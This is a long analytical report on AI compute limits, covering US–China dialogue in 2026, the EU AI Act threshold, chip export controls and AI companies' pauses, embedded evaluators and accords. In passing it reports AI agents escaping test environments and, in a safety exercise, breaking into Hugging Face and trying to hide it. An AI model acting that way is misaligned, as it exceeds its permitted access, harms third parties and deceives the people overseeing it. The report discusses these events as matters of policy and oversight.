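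None of the targets had nuclear weapons. When North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions. A coalition could probably threaten a small country that has a few thousand chips, but threatening Russia would be much riskier. The middle-power draft faces this problem from the start because the countries it most needs to stop are the United States and China. France and India could bring nuclear weapons into the coalition, but that would make a confrontation even more dangerous.

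Economic pressure can lead to war too. In 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil to make Japan stop its expansion in Asia, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor less than five months later. Japan's leaders thought they had to act before their fuel ran out. A superpower under a complete embargo might similarly speed up its AI programme or seize the factories it needed, especially if it thought it was close to winning.

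Supporters of coercion can reply that doing nothing is also dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that an AI race is driven by the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that this same belief makes the race likely to cause a war, because it gives a rival a reason to attack before anyone builds it. The risk of enforcing an agreement should therefore be compared with the risk of having none. This is a good argument for trying to restrain both superpowers, but it does not show that an embargo or an airstrike would be safer than a race.

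Barnett thinks a coalition could manage a few uncooperative states through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force, but enough untracked chips in those states could make the whole system unworkable. This is a reason to stop selling chips to a holdout early, before it has many to defend. A higher cap would also give sanctions more time to work, since a small holdout would at first need years rather than days to exceed it.

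## What governments have agreed on AI since 2024

While researchers were drafting treaties, the United States and China agreed on much smaller things. They set up talks about AI, promised to warn each other of serious incidents, and said people should stay in charge of some military decisions. None of this limits compute, and neither government appears to have proposed such a limit to the other. The arrangements that do affect compute are a European law and American-led controls on chips.

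### Five steps between Washington and Beijing

| Date and place | What the two sides said | Form | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | They exchanged views on AI risks. | Talks between officials | Nothing to check |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. | Public affirmation by both presidents | None |
| May 2026, Beijing | They would start a government dialogue on AI. | Remarks by officials after the summit | Nothing to check |
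| September 2026, Washington | They would hold regular talks and open a channel for AI incidents. | Separate written statements | None |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. | Spoken account by one American official | None |

The United States and China expected their Geneva meeting to be the first of a series. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and that the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that a second round never reached the agenda after President Trump returned to office in early 2025.

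In Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Each already thought the rule was sensible, so officials negotiated only when and how to announce it. This is the easy case in Coe and Vaynman's model of cheating, because a government probably gains little by letting software launch its missiles, so its rival doesn't need inspectors. For the same reason, the statement is weak evidence that the two governments could limit something they both want.

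The talks resumed after a scare in April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Their account fits Weisiger's suggestion that fear can lead rivals to negotiate even if their relationship has not changed. But the relationship had changed somewhat, because the two countries had agreed on a tariff truce in October 2025.

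At the Beijing summit in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that they had agreed to start a dialogue. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had still signed nothing on AI four months later.

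The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. After the leaders met, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes similar wording from China's foreign ministry. But the governments issued parallel statements instead of a joint text. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the ministry kept writing "AI".

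### Did the November session take place?

The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November and that officials had already discussed the agenda and participants several times. There seems to be no public account of a session that day, so it is uncertain whether it took place.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was a leaders' meeting, not the planned session of officials. The newspaper also says the two sides had agreed to meet again within the fourth quarter. If so, a December session would still be on time.

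### What an incident channel would need

The September statements omit most of the details the incident channel needs to work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, but the White House announcement does not define an incident.

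Washington and Beijing need a channel for discussing AI incidents. In 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. If American agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack, and Washington would have to persuade Beijing otherwise within hours.

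In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need laws or rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff to judge the reports. Triolo thinks the channel could be useful even in tense periods but will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

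If China reports nothing through the channel for a year, Washington cannot tell whether China had no incidents, failed to notice them or decided not to report them. More staff would not fix this. A chip register is less prone to this problem because a monitor can compare it with factory records.

### The understanding in Shenzhen

Bessent described the newest understanding in a television interview on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met. No written statement released after the talks included it, as VOA reported the following week.

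Bessent worded the rule in two ways during the interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a person. Many warships have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. Using them that way would break the first version but not the second.

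The Chinese version is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Trump said both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards. When reporters asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

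*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring seems hard because a satellite cannot show whether an officer or a program chose a target, and a government would be very unlikely to show a rival the command records that might. Even those records could be misleading, since an officer might approve a machine's recommendation in two seconds without examining it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

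### "Nothing to do with competition"

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead.

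The rule targets the rented compute that a cap inside China would miss. Washington will decide how many of the best American chips non-American companies can install in the five countries. This is something like the reverse of a regional zone, in which the countries would set the limits themselves. Four of the five belong to ASEAN, whose members could have jointly limited foreign customers' use of their data centres.

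Sales of less advanced chips have been slow too. Around the May summit, the Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, according to a Reuters report that Fudan University cites. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so the approvals covered up to 750,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a sixth of what IFP says is available to China. The licensed chips were still not selling in September, and in November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders".

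Part of the reason is that China wants to build its own chip industry. American rules also require the chips to pass through the United States for testing, and Beijing worries that someone could tamper with them or install a backdoor there. Beijing would presumably be just as suspicious of American-designed tracking devices.

Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He is right that two governments can keep humans in command while racing to build better AI, but if the understanding had much practical effect, it would affect the competition. Liao says China's armed forces want AI so that they can make decisions faster than their adversaries. A rule that made them wait for a person could take away some of that advantage. Bessent's remark therefore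 makes most sense if neither side expects the rule to slow it down much.

### Modest talks or a bargain?

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing in July 2026, thought the dialogue should not be a negotiation at all. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test AI models before release and how they reduce the risks they find. The list of topics would be short:

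- cyberattacks carried out with AI;
- help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons;
- errors that could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure.

The United States and China would act in parallel, each adopting whatever it found useful, and neither would change its policy in return for a change by the other. Export controls, Chinese access to American models and China's preference for releasing models openly would stay off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander would allow red lines or limits on release later, once repeated contact had restored a minimum of trust.

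MacCarthy and Schonander are responding to two more ambitious proposals, which they think go beyond what the next phase of talks can achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as cyber operations and the theft of models. McGuire has since said that the September results may be close to the most the present relationship allows, according to VOA. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

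The modest approach of parallel action has a good chance of producing meetings because it requires almost no trust, but it could not produce a cap on computing. A government may test its models more carefully whatever its rival does, since its own citizens benefit. It has much less reason to limit its own computing unless its rival does the same, and parallel action excludes that kind of exchange. Technical meetings could still prepare for a cap if they gave both sides common ways to measure training runs, but the two sides would eventually have to negotiate the cap itself.

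Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai also expect little in the short term. They think the conditions for broad cooperation are missing and that this makes regular communication more valuable. They note that Bessent's emphasis on terrorists and criminals shifted attention from military rivalry to a threat both governments could acknowledge.

They disagree with the Brookings commentary mainly over the chip issue, which they call the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". They say China is unlikely to accept conditional licences as a substitute for fair market access, or to build important computing infrastructure on supplies that Washington could cut off. By this reasoning, the 16 November rule counts against the AI talks even if nobody raises it there.

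The dialogue may run smoothly but leave out compute if American officials keep chips off the agenda. If Chinese officials insist on including chips, the two sides would at least discuss the resource that a cap would limit, but any new export control could stop the talks. The views of a few researchers do not establish what Beijing will do. So far, Beijing has continued the dialogue while complaining about the controls.

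China and the United States also disagree about where the talks should lead. On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the United Nations should have a central role in global AI governance, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language service. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A compute agreement between two governments would not need the UN, but one that bound other countries' data centres would closely resemble the global governance Kratsios rejects.

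### Europe's threshold

The European Union has written a training compute threshold into law, which the US federal government and China have not. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It may continue training, but it must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

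The threshold is ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft and 2.5 times the estimated size of DeepSeek-R1's training run. A developer with 100,000 H100s could reach it in about three days, well before the notification would be due.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission relies mainly on the developer's own figures for training compute, because the Act does not set up a register of chips.

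The law also applies to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, wherever the models were trained. The EU can therefore use access to its market as leverage over companies abroad, which a purely territorial compute zone could not do. It has no such leverage over a developer that keeps a model for its own research or supplies only its own government.

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This probably made agreement easier, because the 27 member states want to keep control over their national security. But rival governments fear military uses most. A US–China agreement with the same exclusion would let either side train a model of any size in a military data centre. Without the exclusion, the agreement would need inspectors in military data centres, where governments least want them.

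The United States once had a similar reporting duty under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The US government would need a rule like it again before it could reliably notify China of large American training runs.

### Clubs that limit outsiders

In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting the AI supply chain. The partners are Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. The ten countries promised to protect goods, software, data and components that would give a hostile actor a substantial military or intelligence advantage. They also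 plan joint working groups on subjects such as supply-chain cooperation and AI security.

The reported terms do not limit how many chips a member may own or how large a model it may train. Pax Silica, the State Department's earlier supply-chain initiative, has no such limits either. Six of the nine partners (Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) had already signed its founding declaration in December 2025. China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco declaration by objecting to closed and exclusive circles in AI.

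The signatories include South Korea but not Taiwan or the Netherlands, the homes of TSMC and ASML. The United States already influences both through export controls and bilateral diplomacy, but the group would need them as members to become an enforcement coalition that could jointly decide to withhold chips from holdouts.

Membership does not always spare a country from American restrictions either. Singapore signed the declaration but is still on the list of countries that need licences under the rule of 16 November. Its government accepted a shared duty to keep technology from rivals, yet non-American companies in Singapore face a limit that American companies there do not. Other small states may ask for better terms before they join a coalition that limits compute.

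### Norms, channels and caps

The two rivals have made the most progress on principles that nobody can verify. The technical studies would suggest starting with chips, because counting them is much easier than proving that an officer made a decision. The governments seem to have chosen subjects by how little they would have to give up. This supports one half of Gray's paradox, that enemies agree only on limits that barely constrain them.

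An incident channel requires more of governments than agreeing to a principle, since each must collect information from its own companies and reveal some of it. A good early sign that the channel works would be a government sending a warning that is embarrassing to itself. If it does work, governments could use the same staff and secure lines to notify each other of large training runs.

No government has raised a cap on AI compute in the talks, so the absence of one does not show that inspections were too intrusive or that a bargain was impossible. But governments that thought a cap was within reach would probably have raised it. Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He has also called the technology almost completely good, so he has little reason to make concessions for a limit.

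All this happened without a political settlement. In May the two leaders endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and in Shenzhen they agreed to draw up a plan for it (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). That language describes calmer relations but does not resolve the disputes over Taiwan or export controls. Calmer relations do seem to have helped, because the Geneva dialogue lapsed in 2025 and resumed only after the tariff truce.

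The AI dialogue also depends on trade policy in practice, because the same officials, Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng, run both the dialogue and the trade negotiations. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless they extend it again. If it lapsed and the AI talks continued, that would be much better evidence that rivals can separate AI from trade than anything they have signed so far.

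## Agreements among AI companies

A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so they could limit it without waiting for the American and Chinese governments. As of early December 2026, no group of rival AI companies appears to have done so. That year, however, leading American developers postponed some training, let outsiders examine their work and signed a joint accord at the White House.

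| Step in 2026 | What it promised or proposed | Limit on compute | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic's revised policy | A weaker promise to pause | None | Mainly the company | Criticism |
| July: employees' letter | A request for government help | None | Nobody | None |
| September: Amodei's essay and OpenAI's reply | Outside evaluators inside both companies | None | The evaluators | Public criticism |
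| September: White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits | None | Auditors that each company hires | No legal penalty |
| November: OpenAI's proposal | Common limits on AI capability | None directly | Undecided | Undecided |
| November: Anthropic's delay | A large training run starts at least six weeks late | A delay without a cap | Mainly the company | Possible claims by investors |

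### Pausing alone

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that pledge in February and no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many people in the industry think progress may have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

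OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of its own work after its agents escaped from test environments. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it said it would pause training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also dropped a planned release after the new model did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Its rivals remained free to continue, and a pause after an accident is fairly weak evidence of restraint because the company may have needed the time for repairs anyway.

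Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). The company says no incident caused this delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so six weeks would use up 12% to 23% of that lead.

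Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. But it also notes that Anthropic's 26 October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A company can face legal claims over a false prospectus, which makes the delay more believable than an ordinary promise. The postponed run could still be bigger than first planned, because a company whose stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year would have about 11% more computing power after six weeks.

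Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. The waits are meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Even if building a successor took no time, a 60- to 90-day wait would allow only four to six rounds of self-improvement a year, compared with 26 under the 14-day rule. Safety research is exempt from Anthropic's wait, and the company decides which research qualifies.

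### From a letter to an accord

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They did not call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), and they could not commit their employers to anything.

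Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and proposed three steps:

- Every leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

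Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the proposals the same day. None of the four companies has announced a joint limit under the second step.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that no industry-wide slowdown was needed, and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also left the decision to each company. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, he said a company should not release a product unless it is confident the product is safe. That rule would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the model and had not released it.

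The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work. The accord is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*) and sets no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

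The accord does not limit chips or training runs. Its signatories would also be a poor basis for a compute cap, because only two of the five largest owners of AI compute, Google and Meta, signed. Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Nvidia signed, but the accord does not restrict which customers it may supply.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will at least be able to see whether the companies have hired auditors. They know less about an earlier voluntary framework for testing models, which the White House reviewed with several companies in August and declined to publish. In Fortune (2026), the former Biden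 official Chris McGuire called the secrecy "baffling". Beijing could hardly treat an unpublished framework as evidence of American restraint.

### A limit on scores

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the proposal closest to a common cap. He suggested that developers agree not to cross a certain level of capability until they can monitor AI behaviour better, according to bdnews24's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Altman supported him, but OpenAI did not announce an agreement with any other company.

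Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability p of coming next, based on the text before it. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over all the tokens in the text, so a lower score means better predictions. Exame reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a sample of OpenAI's internal code. Pachocki expects important new capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.91 means a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token, and 0.69 means about 50%.

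Companies cannot compare these scores directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its average score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the values of −log p add up to 910 for each. The score is 0.91 if a company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, but 0.70 if it divides it into 1,300. Measuring per character would remove this difference, but the companies would also need a shared test that none of their models had seen in training.

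Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on this score alone would not have covered most of the company's progress in that period. Pachocki acknowledges the need for other measurements too.

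Unlike a fixed compute cap, a capability limit would not weaken as algorithms improved. But checking the limit by measuring a model's perplexity requires running the model, while an outsider can learn something about compute from chip sales and electricity use. Companies whose evaluators already have access to the models could use such a limit more easily than two hostile governments.

### Evaluators inside the company

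On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can follow decisions during training, which an auditor who tests a finished model cannot do. They could also check whether a postponed run had secretly begun, which would answer much of Tech Trenches' objection.

METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. A later post by the blogger thezvi, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that the access falls short of what the companies promised because protecting intellectual property makes access expensive.

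Negotiations over publication were difficult too. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In the final arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, but METR may then say publicly that a removal was unjustified. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit with less access, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

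Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers details of its compute and training too commercially sensitive to publish. Compute is not among the categories closed to METR, so METR's staff may be able to learn the size of a training run but not disclose it. An evaluator could still help verify a compute cap by confirming that a run was below the limit without giving the exact figure.

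Outsiders also have reason to doubt that evaluators are independent or numerous enough. The companies choose their own evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says METR received some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic's second evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, expects to invest heavily in the partnership, which gives it a commercial reason to keep it. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, and says that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

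Chinese regulators have stronger legal powers, but these mainly cover AI services offered to the public. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider must cooperate with inspections and, on request, explain its training data and algorithms. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment. The rules exempt models not offered to the public in China, so they do not guarantee that regulators can see a model in training. METR can do so at Anthropic, but only because the company agreed. Neither arrangement gives a foreign government any access.

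### When restraint looks like collusion

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. A limit on training could look like such an agreement, and Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, reports that some US specialists fear this.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google on 18 September. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that customers would therefore get less for their money. The subscribers cite the responses to Amodei's essay and the July letter as evidence. They accept that each company may slow its own work but object to collective restraint.

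The plaintiffs' case looks weak on the known facts. They have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements are usually not enough. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation, as the employees did. The companies' best defence is probably that they never bound themselves to anything, which is also why their statements do little to limit AI.

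A signed compute cap would be harder to defend. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies might have a better argument if they limited only a few exceptionally dangerous training runs, but they could not be confident of winning. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

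Amodei acknowledged the problem and wanted the government to mediate talks between companies or at least make them legally possible. Even if federal prosecutors promised not to sue, customers still could, so the companies would probably want protection in a statute. Congress could also impose a cap directly, and the companies would then not need an agreement with one another. Agreements on common testing methods and better security carry less legal risk because they need not reduce what any company produces.

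Suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable even if the lawsuit fails. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and asks why the industry should regulate itself. *The American Conservative* argues that expensive rules would protect established companies from new ones. A cap that applied only to the largest training runs would spare most small developers but could still stop the strongest of them from catching up.

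### Developers outside the pact

Companies from rival countries have occasionally signed the same pledge without a political settlement between their governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, China's Zhipu AI joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most serious risks below an acceptable level. But each company set its own limits, and Anthropic's revision of its policy in February shows how easily a developer can loosen limits it sets itself.

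No Chinese developer signed the White House accord. Their absence matters more for a slowdown than for an audit, because an American company gains from finding faults in its own models whatever Chinese companies do. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He later estimated that American companies were at most about a year ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies delayed by a year or two while Chinese companies kept their pace, the American companies would lose their lead.

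He proposes widening the lead first, through tighter export controls, better security and measures against distillation (training one model on another's answers). If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, slower American progress would also slow them somewhat. But they might respond by investing more in their own research.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* doubts that chip controls would be enough. It describes a KU Leuven and Future of Life Institute model of a two-player race, in which the leader may pause while the country behind overtakes it. That danger ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. Amodei's essay devotes much more space to chips than to sharing incident information with Beijing, which might increase that fear.

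The controls also make his proposal look hostile to China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

### Governments that want to win

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". An administration with that view is unlikely to give companies legal protection to restrain one another. It has still intervened over particular models. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, and OpenAI later delayed the full release of one of its own models after officials raised concerns about its capabilities. These interventions limited who could use finished models but did not stop the companies from training new ones.

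Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also opposes stopping or pausing AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. The blogger thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. His answer would show whether his main disagreement with treaty supporters is about China's compliance, or whether he would oppose a pause even with perfect verification.

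### Could a national pact prepare a treaty?

Supporters of a national pact can reply that it would be useful even if China stayed out at first. Auditors would learn what records they need, and companies would have to agree on how to measure a training run. Nuclear inspection is a precedent, since the IAEA requires states to keep their own accounts of nuclear material and then checks them. A compute treaty could likewise begin with national auditors and have foreign inspectors check their work.

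The New Indian Express points out that nobody outside a data centre can tell whether it is training a successor model or answering users' questions. An embedded evaluator could tell the difference. National pacts could therefore prepare for limits on activities that satellites cannot detect, if evaluators gained enough experience before governments began to negotiate.

The White House accord requires auditors to assess whether safety controls function, but not to record how much computing a training run used. The companies could add that requirement when they meet to set common standards, without limiting anyone's output. China would still have little reason to trust auditors hired by American companies.
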